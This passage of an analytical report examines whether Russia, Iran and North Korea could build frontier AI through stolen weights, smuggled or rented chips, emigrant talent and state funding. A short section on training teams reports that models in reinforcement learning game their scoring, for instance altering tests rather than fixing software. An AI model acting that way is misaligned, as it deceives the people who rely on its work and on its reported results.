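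This happened even though the Soviet Union had many spies. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence about 4,000 pages of documents on how the country collected Western technology. Soviet ministries listed what they wanted, and the intelligence services got it. Vetrov identified more than 200 officers doing this work abroad.

The thefts did help in some areas. A US government report in 1985 estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The report's purpose was to make the case for stricter technology controls, which was a reason to emphasise Soviet gains. Even so, a state with a large electronics industry and thousands of engineers probably could use stolen chip designs to make faster progress.

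The remaining lag had several causes. Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips and disk drives, and export controls kept them from buying the best Western equipment. Copying also committed Soviet engineers to a design that IBM was about to replace. Engineers who might have tried Lebedev's approach spent much of the 1970s working out how IBM's machines worked, though nobody can know whether his approach would have done better.

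### Battleships and jet fighters

Copying may also have become harder over time. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves a country much time or money. They compare Imperial Germany with present-day China. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within about three years. China has struggled to match American jet fighters despite extensive espionage. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than eleven years after the American F-22.

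A modern fighter jet is hard to copy because its parts depend on one another. A change to the engine affects heat, weight, fuel and the aircraft's visibility to radar, and engineers have to test these together. A stolen drawing shows the final shape of a part but not the failed versions that led to it.

The article led to a published debate with Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). Two cases are a narrow basis for a general claim about complexity, because the challengers also differed. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, with its own advanced steel and arms companies, while China was much poorer when it began trying to catch up in military aircraft. China's slower progress could reflect lower absorptive capacity as much as the complexity of the aircraft.

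China's record since 2018 also makes the argument look weaker. By 2025 China had built hundreds of J-20s, whereas the United States built fewer than 200 F-22s before ending production in 2011. Two new Chinese combat aircraft appeared in flight in December 2024. Outsiders cannot easily judge how good these aircraft are, but China has clearly learned to develop and build advanced fighters.

China invested in its ability to learn from foreign technology. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research*, describes a Chinese policy called "introduce, digest, absorb, and re-innovate". According to a 2006 assessment, China had about 400 centres, with some 50,000 staff, that analysed and distributed information about foreign science and technology, mostly from public sources. The government also paid for laboratories and engineering centres that could turn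 this information into products. Cheung thinks access to former Soviet technology may have helped parts of the defence industry advance by a generation or more, but weak high-precision manufacturing remained a major obstacle.

### Copying a model and learning to train one

Stolen AI models are easier to use than stolen jet engine parts. A state that steals a turbine blade can measure its shape and analyse its metal, but it still has to learn how to make thousands of blades that don't crack. A stolen file of weights is a perfect copy of the finished product, so in Cohen and Levinthal's terms γ is close to 1 for anyone with suitable chips and a few competent engineers. Gilli and Gilli's argument is therefore weak evidence that a state could not *use* a stolen model.

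The absorptive capacity argument applies much better to training a new model. The field is complex and changes quickly, each method builds on earlier ones, a company writes its code for its own machines, and much of the skill is tacit.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of skill by interviewing British scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser, the TEA laser. None of his interviewees had succeeded using published papers alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one, and even that did not guarantee success.

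Meta's training of OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, illustrates the equivalent skill in AI. The company trained it on 992 Nvidia A100 chips and published the engineers' logbook. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The training also became unstable several times, and the model's errors began to rise. The engineers usually went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

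Anyone who reads the logbook can learn what the engineers did, but it is harder to learn when to do it. Some rises in error go away by themselves, so stopping for each one wastes time, but waiting too long can waste days of work on a thousand chips. An engineer who has watched several large runs has a better sense of which rises will go away. The logbook also shows that people can write down more of this skill than one might expect, so a thief who took a company's internal messages and experiment records along with its code would get part of it.

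A developer can also hire people who already have the skill. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that this works quickly, because newcomers must learn how a particular company operates. AI has some strong counterexamples, such as xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It hired researchers from leading AI companies, bought a huge number of chips, and had a model near the frontier by early 2025. But few states under sanctions can recruit such people, and Russia has been losing researchers to other countries.

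AI may be making prior knowledge less important. An engineer in Tehran can ask a downloaded model to explain an unfamiliar training program, find errors in it or adapt it to different chips. Ten years ago, that would have required an experienced colleague. A model's advice does not replace experience running large training jobs, but it probably raises γ most for the developers who know least.

Published methods offer a rough test of how much absorptive capacity still matters, because every country can read them without stealing anything. DeepSeek published its sparse attention method, along with code, in September 2025, and 14 months later Sber released a large model that used it. No Iranian or North Korean developer is publicly known to have trained a large model with it. Sber's engineers had more relevant experience, so the difference fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory, but Sber also had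 far more chips, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of chips.

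## Compute: the input that cannot be copied

Sber has more experience and more chips than any Iranian or North Korean developer, and chips are easier to measure than experience. A rough count of a developer's chips is enough to estimate how large a model it could train and how long that would take. Chips are also the one input that spies cannot copy. A hacker can copy a weights file in hours, but every additional chip has to be manufactured.

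### From a design to a working chip

A chip design, stolen or original, is of little use without a factory to make it, as Russia has found. Two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed their own processors and paid the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. TSMC stopped deliveries after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. More than 300,000 finished or half-finished processors stayed in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The companies could not just send their designs elsewhere, because changing manufacturers means redesigning most of the chip. The government considered two Chinese manufacturers, but they were unwilling to make chips for Russia because they feared American sanctions.

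Russian factories are far from being able to make advanced AI chips themselves. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Russian companies hope to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a generation that TSMC began selling in 2011. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, is a 7-nanometre design. Even if Russia met its 2030 target, its factories could not make the A100 from a complete set of stolen plans.

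A state that buys finished chips avoids this problem but still has to power and cool them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data centre with as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The centre's computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. An Nvidia cluster would need less, because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which fans or liquid must carry away.

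Chips also break. In 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most developers use for AI). Over 54 days, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about eight a day, and attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs. Meta can get replacements from its supplier, but a developer with smuggled chips has to buy spares in advance or carry on with fewer.

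### How long a training run takes

The basic calculation is:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. But it spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or other chips, so a good team might get 40% of the maximum, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

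Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On 100,000 H100s it would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days

The same calculation for smaller runs and fewer chips gives:

| Model | Operations | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years |
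| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 days | 2 months | 20 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2 days | 17 days | 5½ months |
| GigaChat 4 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1½ days | 14 days | 4½ months |

A thousand chips could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations in about three months, which is enough for a serious model but nowhere near enough to repeat Grok 4.

The leaders' newest models probably took even more compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 took around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. This figure is an extrapolation because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute, and for some models Epoch AI has to estimate it from test scores.

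A developer can't make up for a lack of chips by training for longer. Chips and methods improve during a long run, so a rival who starts later with better ones can finish first. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. Finishing a run the size of Grok 4's in that time would take about 53,000 H100s.

The 40% figure also depends on skilled engineers and fast connections between chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for Chinese companies using the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At 15%, training Grok 4 on 100,000 chips would take about 390 days instead of 145. An inexperienced team with smuggled chips might do no better than 15%, in which case it would need far more chips than the table shows.

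### Experiments use more compute than the final run

Developers also need chips to work out what to train. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

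A developer with 1,000 H100s would need five and a half months for the final training run of a model the size of Kimi K2.5. If that run used 22.6% of the project's compute, as at MiniMax, the whole project would take about two years. At OpenAI's smaller share, it would take nearly five years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

Gref, Sber's chief executive, thinks Russian models trail Chinese ones by six months, and he blames Russia's disadvantage in compute. Krainov of Yandex also expects unequal access to compute to make Russia lag, according to BFM.ru.

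Stolen experimental records would save a thief some of this compute. Denain and Wu looked for a similar saving among companies behind the frontier, which should need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' papers and models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. Even with no experiments, the final training run for a model like Grok 4 would occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

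### Russia's chips

Russia imports its AI chips, and since 2022 it has had trouble getting them. *The Wall Street Journal* analysed UN trade data and found that Russian imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. The newspaper also reported that the share coming from China and Hong Kong rose from about 22% in 2021 to 92%.

Russia's chip imports from China and Hong Kong seem to have fallen by about a third between 2021 and 2024, even though their share of the total rose, so they don't appear to have replaced the missing chips. If Russia's total imports in 2021 are set at 100 units, about 22 came from China and Hong Kong. In 2024 the total was 16 units, and 92% of that is about 15.

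The 84% figure probably overstates the loss because, as the Atlantic Council points out, it omits some shipments through third countries. It is also two years old and measures one year's purchases rather than how many chips Russia has. But other countries were buying far more AI chips in 2024 than in 2021, so even a much smaller fall would have left Russia further behind.

The supercomputers that Russian companies have made public are old. Yandex's three, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, all started work in 2021, according to CNews. They use A100s, as does Christofari Neo, the better of Sber's two. Before the invasion, Chervonenkis was 19th on the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. It is now 101st and Christofari Neo is 167th, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters article published by KSL. The list is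 an imperfect guide to AI computing power, because it ranks machines by a different kind of arithmetic from the kind used in AI and many companies do not enter theirs.

Yandex's three machines have 3,776 A100s between them, according to its specifications. An A100 does about a third as much useful work as an H100, so all three machines together would need about four months for a training run the size of GigaChat 4's and about 34 years for one the size of Grok 4's. Yandex could not easily combine them, because they are separate machines at two sites.

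Christofari Neo has only about 800 A100s and would need about a year and a half to train GigaChat 4. Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra less than five months before GigaChat 4, so it almost certainly has chips that are not on the list. The Russia Program's argument that Russian companies can adapt models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch is too pessimistic, at least for Sber.

Some of the unlisted chips may have come through India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year. Each server can hold eight AI chips such as the H100, so the shipments may have contained nearly 8,900. That many H100s could train GigaChat 4 in about 16 days but would need almost four and a half years to train Grok 4.

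Russia also has too few sites that can house large numbers of chips. According to the Russia Program, the country's data centres had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid capacity in April 2024, roughly 1% of Russia's generating capacity. Russia therefore has plenty of electricity overall, but developers struggle to find suitable sites with a large enough grid connection. Banks including Sber said in late 2024 that finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre around Moscow or St Petersburg could take up to three years. At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 60 megawatts is enough for about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

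### Ukrainian strikes on data centres

In October 2026 Ukraine began attacking Russian data centres. On the night of 7–8 October, drones hit Yandex's site at Sasovo, which housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. The next night they hit Kaluga, Yandex's largest data centre, and the company said the attack had completely disabled several modules there (Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026)). Two nights later they hit Vladimir, where Yandex kept a third supercomputer, Galushkin.

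On 14 October drones struck a data centre that Sber was building at Balakovo, next to a nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. Photographs suggest the buildings were damaged, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). A Russian state news agency had reported that the site would house the country's biggest supercomputer from 2027.

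The sites that Ukraine hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex restored most services but permanently lost about 3% of the cloud customer data that the strikes affected.

Accounts of the damage to Yandex's supercomputers conflict. Four specialists told the Russian science publication T-invariant that the company's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Yandex's data centres cool their equipment with outside air, so smoke could have carried soot onto the circuit boards, where it can cause short circuits because it conducts electricity. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which republished T-invariant's article, says that cleaning could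 take months and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

Less than two weeks later, Yandex said all three supercomputers had survived undamaged and were being moved to new sites. The company knows their condition better than outside specialists do, but it also has reason to reassure customers and shareholders. It gave no date for restarting the machines, so even if they were undamaged, Yandex lost the use of them for at least some weeks.

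Gref described Russia's lag in September, before the first attack, so the strikes cannot have caused it. Sber still released GigaChat 4 six weeks after the attack on Balakovo. The strikes may do more harm in future, by delaying the new supercomputer and forcing companies to spread their chips over smaller, better-protected sites. Engineers prefer to keep the chips for a large training run close together because the chips must exchange data constantly.

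A stolen model would be much easier to protect from drones than the chips that run it, because a government can keep copies of the weights in a dozen places. It would still need working chips to run them.

### Iran's GPU farm

Iran has planned a national "GPU farm", a shared cluster for AI training. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, said in 2025 that the country had obtained the equipment and would have all the GPUs running by late September, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. He warned that "the country's circumstances" might cause a short delay. Iran had fought a 12-day war with Israel that June.

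Afshin did not say how many GPUs Iran had or which model they were, which matters more than the opening date. Five hundred H100s would be very useful to Iranian universities but would take about 11 months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. American and Israeli attacks in 2026 reportedly damaged the national AI platform that the GPUs were meant to support. It is unclear how many chips Iran lost, if any.

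Iran also lacks reliable electricity. It has abundant oil and gas but has had repeated blackouts in recent years, and the government has closed offices and factories to save power. A training cluster needs a steady supply for months. The government could give one cluster priority over homes and factories, so the shortages are a bigger obstacle to an AI industry than to a single project.

Iran has imported a lot of computing equipment for bitcoin mining, which is a reason not to overestimate sanctions. In 2021 the blockchain analysis company Elliptic estimated that 4.5% of the world's bitcoin mining took place there. But bitcoin machines are much easier to obtain and use than AI chips. Chinese companies sell them freely, and each machine works independently, so a miner can buy a few at a time and put them in any warehouse with cheap electricity.

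### North Korea's gaming cards

North Korean researchers have apparently used an Nvidia GeForce graphics card, made for computer games, for AI research, according to a 2025 report by the Institute for National Security Strategy, a think tank linked to South Korea's intelligence agency. Press accounts of the report called the card the RTX 2700, but Nvidia never sold a card with that name. It was probably an error for the RTX 2070, which came out in October 2018.

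Whichever GeForce RTX card it was, someone must have smuggled it into North Korea, because the UN Security Council banned exports of electrical equipment and machinery to the country in December 2017, and Nvidia sold no RTX cards before September 2018.

The RTX 2070 has eight gigabytes of memory, a tenth as much as an H100, and performs AI calculations less than a tenth as fast. It is good enough for recognising faces or speech, or for running a small language model. Training a large model on such cards would be extremely slow, because they also lack the fast connections that data-centre chips use to exchange data. The published research may not reflect the best hardware in the country, since the military and the hacking groups have no reason to describe theirs.

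North Korea's shortage of electricity is a stronger obstacle to a frontier cluster than to a small one. South Korean estimates put the North's output at about 25 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a twenty-fourth of the South's. A data centre drawing 170 megawatts all year, like Horinger at full load, would use 1.5 terawatt-hours, or 6% of that output. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need only about two megawatts, which a government that runs uranium enrichment plants could certainly provide.

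### Why smuggling works better for small numbers

A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers, which a smuggler could send in a handful of lorries. A hundred thousand need 12,500 servers, plus cables, switches and cooling equipment. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale". Each purchase needs a seller willing to risk sanctions, and middlemen charge for the risk.

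More shipments also mean more chances to get caught. Suppose each shipment contains 64 chips and there is a 1% chance that the authorities discover it and close the route. A smuggler who needs 1,000 chips sends 16 shipments and has an 85% chance of finishing. One who needs 100,000 chips sends more than 1,500 shipments, and the chance of finishing on a single route is practically zero. Splitting the shipments across 20 separate routes would help a lot, but the smuggler should still expect to lose more than half of the routes.

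A large cluster is also hard to hide once it is running. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment. By contrast, a thousand chips could sit in an ordinary office building.

China is the main counterexample. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Large-scale smuggling is therefore possible, but Chinese smugglers have advantages that others lack. Factories in China assemble much of the world's electronics, thousands of companies there trade legally in computer parts, and repair shops can fix broken GPUs. Russia has some of these advantages through its trade with China. A large order from a North Korean company would attract attention almost anywhere.

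Even the suspected Indian shipments were tiny by the standards of the leading companies. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, Broadcom ships 8,900 H100 equivalents in less than half a day.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer can build competitive models on rented chips. MiniMax has done so, and Denain and Wu note that it rents all the compute it uses for research and development. A Russian or Iranian developer could try to rent chips through a company registered in a third country. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, compute for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost only about $6 million to $12 million.

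AI compute is available to rent. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. North Korea's IT workers have passed as Americans for months, and opening a cloud account under a false name is probably easier than getting through job interviews. Secretly renting a few hundred chips therefore seems quite feasible for any of the three states.

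Renting 50,000 chips is much harder. A cloud company negotiates at length before selling that much capacity, and it wants to know who will pay. It can also switch the chips off at any time, and the developer would have to put its training data and unfinished model on the cloud company's machines. A state that had just stolen an American company's code would take a serious risk by running it on computers that an American ally can inspect.

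A Chinese cloud provider would be politically safer, but Chinese developers want the same chips. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to worsen as demand grows.

### Chinese chips

Sber said in May 2026 that it wanted Chinese chips for GigaChat, and in October it was still in talks with manufacturers. Vedyakhin, its first deputy chief executive, told Reuters in June that an even bigger problem was Nvidia's control of CUDA, the software that most developers use to program AI chips. Engineers who switch to Huawei's chips have to rewrite and retest a lot of their code. Epoch AI calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years.

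Developers can still train large models on Chinese hardware. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, leaves open whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are already good enough for anything Russia is likely to attempt soon.

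Supply is the greater difficulty. Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

But Russia needs far fewer chips than China does. A tenth of Horinger's capacity, about 8,000 H100-equivalents, could provide several times the computing power of Yandex's three supercomputers and would take little of China's total supply. Whether Russia gets that many may depend more on politics than on manufacturing. Huawei has been under American sanctions since 2019, so it has less to fear from them than the factories that refused to make Russia's processors.

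### More efficient methods

Better methods are the most promising way to compensate for a shortage of chips, and GigaChat 4 is a good example. By the rough estimate above, Sber trained it with about 1% of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Yet its score on Humanity's Last Exam is close to the roughly 25% that xAI reported 16 months earlier for Grok 4 without tools.

The comparison somewhat overstates Sber's achievement. About half of Grok 4's compute went to later rounds of training, which the GigaChat estimate leaves out, so the real ratio may be nearer one to fifty. Sber also built on ideas that DeepSeek had already tested and published, and one exam is a narrow measure. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country needs 100,000 chips to build a very capable model. It suggests that a developer with a few thousand chips can match a frontier model about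 a year and a half later, without stealing anything.

A small developer could use efficient methods to overtake the current leaders only if it found a large improvement and kept it secret, or if extra compute stopped making models much better. Either is possible, but a developer with few chips for experiments is less likely to find the improvement first. Training runs have also kept growing because the leading companies still expect larger ones to be worthwhile.

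## People, money and institutions

Finding more efficient methods takes skilled people, and all three countries produce excellent programmers. At the 2019 world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, Moscow State University came first, Pyongyang's Kim Chaek University of Technology eighth and Tehran's Sharif University of Technology ninth. Far fewer programmers in these countries have experience with large training runs, and the money and working conditions that would keep such people at home are also scarce.

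### What a training team does

Most of the skilled work on a large model happens before the final training run. Some engineers collect text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary writing to include. Others test designs on small models, because nobody can afford to test many at full size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the reason for testing first: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

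A small test can pick the wrong winner. Suppose two training recipes leave these amounts of avoidable error, where *x* is the compute used, in units of 10²⁰ operations:

recipe A: 0.80 × x^(−0.05)

recipe B: 0.84 × x^(−0.06)

A test with *x* = 1 takes one H100 about three days, and recipe A does better in it. Recipe B does better only with about 130 times as much compute. In a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about the size of GigaChat 4's, a developer using A would need 3.3 times as much compute to match B.

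In practice the differences are harder to see than this, because two small runs of the same recipe also give slightly different results. Experienced engineers have watched many promising ideas fail at full size and have a sense of which ones will still work at that size. A thief who steals the test results can copy recipe B, but those results are less useful a year later, when the thief has to choose between two new recipes that nobody has written up.

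Engineers also need judgement after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, models often find ways to score well without doing the task. A model asked to repair software may change the tests instead. Engineers catch this by reading many attempts and noticing what looks odd. They then have to design a scoring program that is harder to exploit.

xAI's Grok 4 suggests that chips cannot fully replace this kind of work. Transformer reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other companies had found. That is only a suspicion, but xAI had hired experienced researchers and had far more chips than Sber, so a weaker team should expect to waste more.

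Companies pay accordingly. In a 2024 study of leading models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs and hardware for 47–67%. The staff share has probably fallen since, because spending on compute has grown fast. The companies can still afford very high salaries. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI.

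### Emigration from Russia

At least 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022 and have not returned, according to Russian officials cited in a *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished. Maksut Shadayev, the digital minister, gave this figure in December 2022, when it equaled up to a tenth of the staff of Russian IT companies. He added that about 80% of them still worked for Russian employers from abroad. Russia had therefore not lost all of their skills, but a foreign company can hire a programmer in Belgrade much more easily than one in Moscow.

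These figures cover all programmers, and there is no reliable count of AI researchers. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russia's technology sector and has since co-founded a startup in Prague, told the *Journal* that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers had left. This is one emigrant's guess, but it is compatible with the official figure because the most talented AI workers are a small share of all programmers. For example, a country might have 10,000 programmers, 20 of whom have led a large training run. If 1,000 programmers leave, including 15 of those 20, the country loses 10% of its programmers and 75% of those with the most useful experience.

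Some of that experience went directly to American companies. A source told Mironenko, in *How Russia is losing the AI race*, that "at least a few" people in important positions on Yandex's language-model team had taken jobs abroad, and that some of them were now at OpenAI. Another source said that skilled people could live very well in Russia, but that Western jobs offered more money and professional satisfaction. Both sources were anonymous. Even a few departures could matter, because few people at any company have led the training of a large model.

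Yandex trained the 100-billion-parameter YaLM from scratch before most of this emigration, and it now builds its flagship models on Qwen. The departures may be part of the reason, but the American ban on A100 sales would also explain the change. Yandex has not said which mattered more.

In March 2022 the Russian government responded to the problem by offering IT workers deferment from military service and cheap mortgages, and by exempting their employers from profit tax. GigaChat 4 shows that Sber, at least, has kept or trained enough people to build a large model.

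### Emigration from Iran

The data for Iran are worse. The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* reports a growing brain drain among AI graduates, partly because few Iranian companies want to hire them, but gives no total. The most reliable figures come from the United States, where a 2014 report by Michael Finn of the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education found that about nine in ten Iranians who had earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities in 2006 were still in the country five years later.

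That figure is old and covers only people who had already gone abroad. In June 2025 the United States barred most new Iranian students, but Canada and Europe remained open to them.

Iran seems to have many AI researchers, judging by a ranking cited in The National that puts it 15th in the world for AI publications. The government wants far more and plans to have 600,000 AI experts by March 2031, according to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025).

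It also uses many of its researchers on its own projects. Recorded Future reports that more than 100 professors and researchers worked on the national AI platform, and more than 70 professors were developing AI assistants for government ministers. The company considers this a likely misuse of research talent. Connecting a downloaded model to a ministry's files teaches a professor something about AI, but not how to train a large model.

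### North Korea's isolated programmers

North Korea loses very few of its specialists because it lets hardly anyone leave. In 2016 a member of its International Mathematical Olympiad team took refuge in the South Korean consulate in Hong Kong. Such escapes are so rare that newspapers around the world covered this one.

This control leaves North Korea isolated. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* ranks the country 145th out of 160 by the number of papers potentially involving AI from 2017 to 2023. The UN Security Council has banned most scientific cooperation with North Korea since November 2016.

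North Korean researchers do have some contact with foreign science. Chinese institutions took part in about 70 of North Korea's 161 papers, and one North Korean researcher, who helped write a paper on controlling the motors in industrial robots, had earned a doctorate at Northeastern University in China. Such joint work keeps North Koreans in touch with foreign methods, but a North Korean engineer cannot spend three years at an AI company such as Moonshot and bring the experience home.

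The regime also has other uses for good programmers. South Korea's defence ministry estimated in 2022 that the North had about 6,800 people in its cyber forces, and thousands more programmers earn money abroad as IT workers. This makes sense for the regime because a programmer with a remote job in America sends money home within weeks, while a language-model project would be held up for weeks by the wait for gaming graphics cards.

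### What a frontier model costs

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train (*Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*). The cost of the most expensive known training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which cites Epoch AI's data. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. The newest models may already have done so, but their developers rarely publish the figures.

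A frontier AI company's yearly compute bill is much larger than the cost of one training run. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate. For the whole first half of the year, the figure was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Much of this money pays for answering customers' questions, so a state that wanted one model for its own use would need less.

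A developer also needs investors who can wait for returns. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to a leaked financial statement cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

Following the leaders is far cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, and that Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Both have probably spent more since. Even so, companies that could rent chips, hire in Beijing and Shanghai, and learn from everyone else's results needed only a few hundred million dollars a year to stay some months behind the leaders.

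### Russian money

Sber has more than that. Its last three-year plan set aside 600 billion roubles for AI, about $7.2 billion at the November 2026 exchange rate, according to *Kommersant*'s *Сбербанк потратится на ИИ в необъявленных объемах* (2026). The plan for 2027–2029 gives no figure, though Gref said the bank would invest in its data centres and might buy companies that run them. Haberler's *Sber, 2027-2029 stratejisinde yapay zekaya öncelik vererek öncü rol hedefliyor* (2026) puts Sber's planned AI investment for 2026 alone at 350 billion roubles, or $4.2 billion.

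Gref also says that using AI earned the bank about 1.5 trillion roubles over three years, according to Prime's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026). The figure may be too high, because a bank can easily credit AI with profits from loans it would have made anyway. Even so, Sber clearly has the money to keep funding AI.

Language models seem to take only a small part of the budget. The experts put the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4 to 6 billion roubles, less than 2% of the 350 billion. Sber presumably spends most of the rest on data centres, chips and AI for ordinary banking.

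Sber's planned AI investment for 2026 is about a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill, but roughly 12 times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in the periods that Denain and Wu studied. The comparison is rough, because Sber's figure covers much more than research and Sber pays smugglers' or middlemen's prices for American chips. Still, a lack of money is unlikely to be why Sber trails the smaller Chinese developers.

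Yandex's revenue in 2024 was about 1.1 trillion roubles (roughly $12 billion at that year's exchange rate), and it made about 189 billion roubles (some $2 billion) before interest, tax and depreciation. It has to divide that money between AI and its taxi, delivery and online marketplace businesses. Yandex could have paid for research on MiniMax's scale, but not for anything close to Anthropic's.

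Beyond these two companies there is little private money. The *Journal* reports that Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The domestic market is also small. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) cites a forecast that the whole Russian generative AI market would be worth 23.4 billion roubles ($280 million) in 2025. Even with every customer in the country, a company that spent $490 million on one training run would not recover the cost that year.

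Borrowing is also expensive in Russia. The central bank raised its main interest rate to 21% in October 2024 and kept it there until June 2025. AI chips lose value quickly, so a company might have to repay a loan for them within four years. For $100 million of chips, the yearly payments would be $28 million at 5% interest and $39 million at 20%. Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on designing machine-learning systems, told Mironenko that Russia was already about a generation and a half behind and that high interest rates would widen the gap.

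### Iran's AI budget

Iran's National Development Fund agreed in January 2025 to give $15.6 million to AI projects in universities and private research centres and to lend another $100 million. The figure in early statements was $20 billion, according to The National. Recorded Future puts the United Arab Emirates' AI budget at about $1.2 billion and Saudi Arabia's at about $2 billion.

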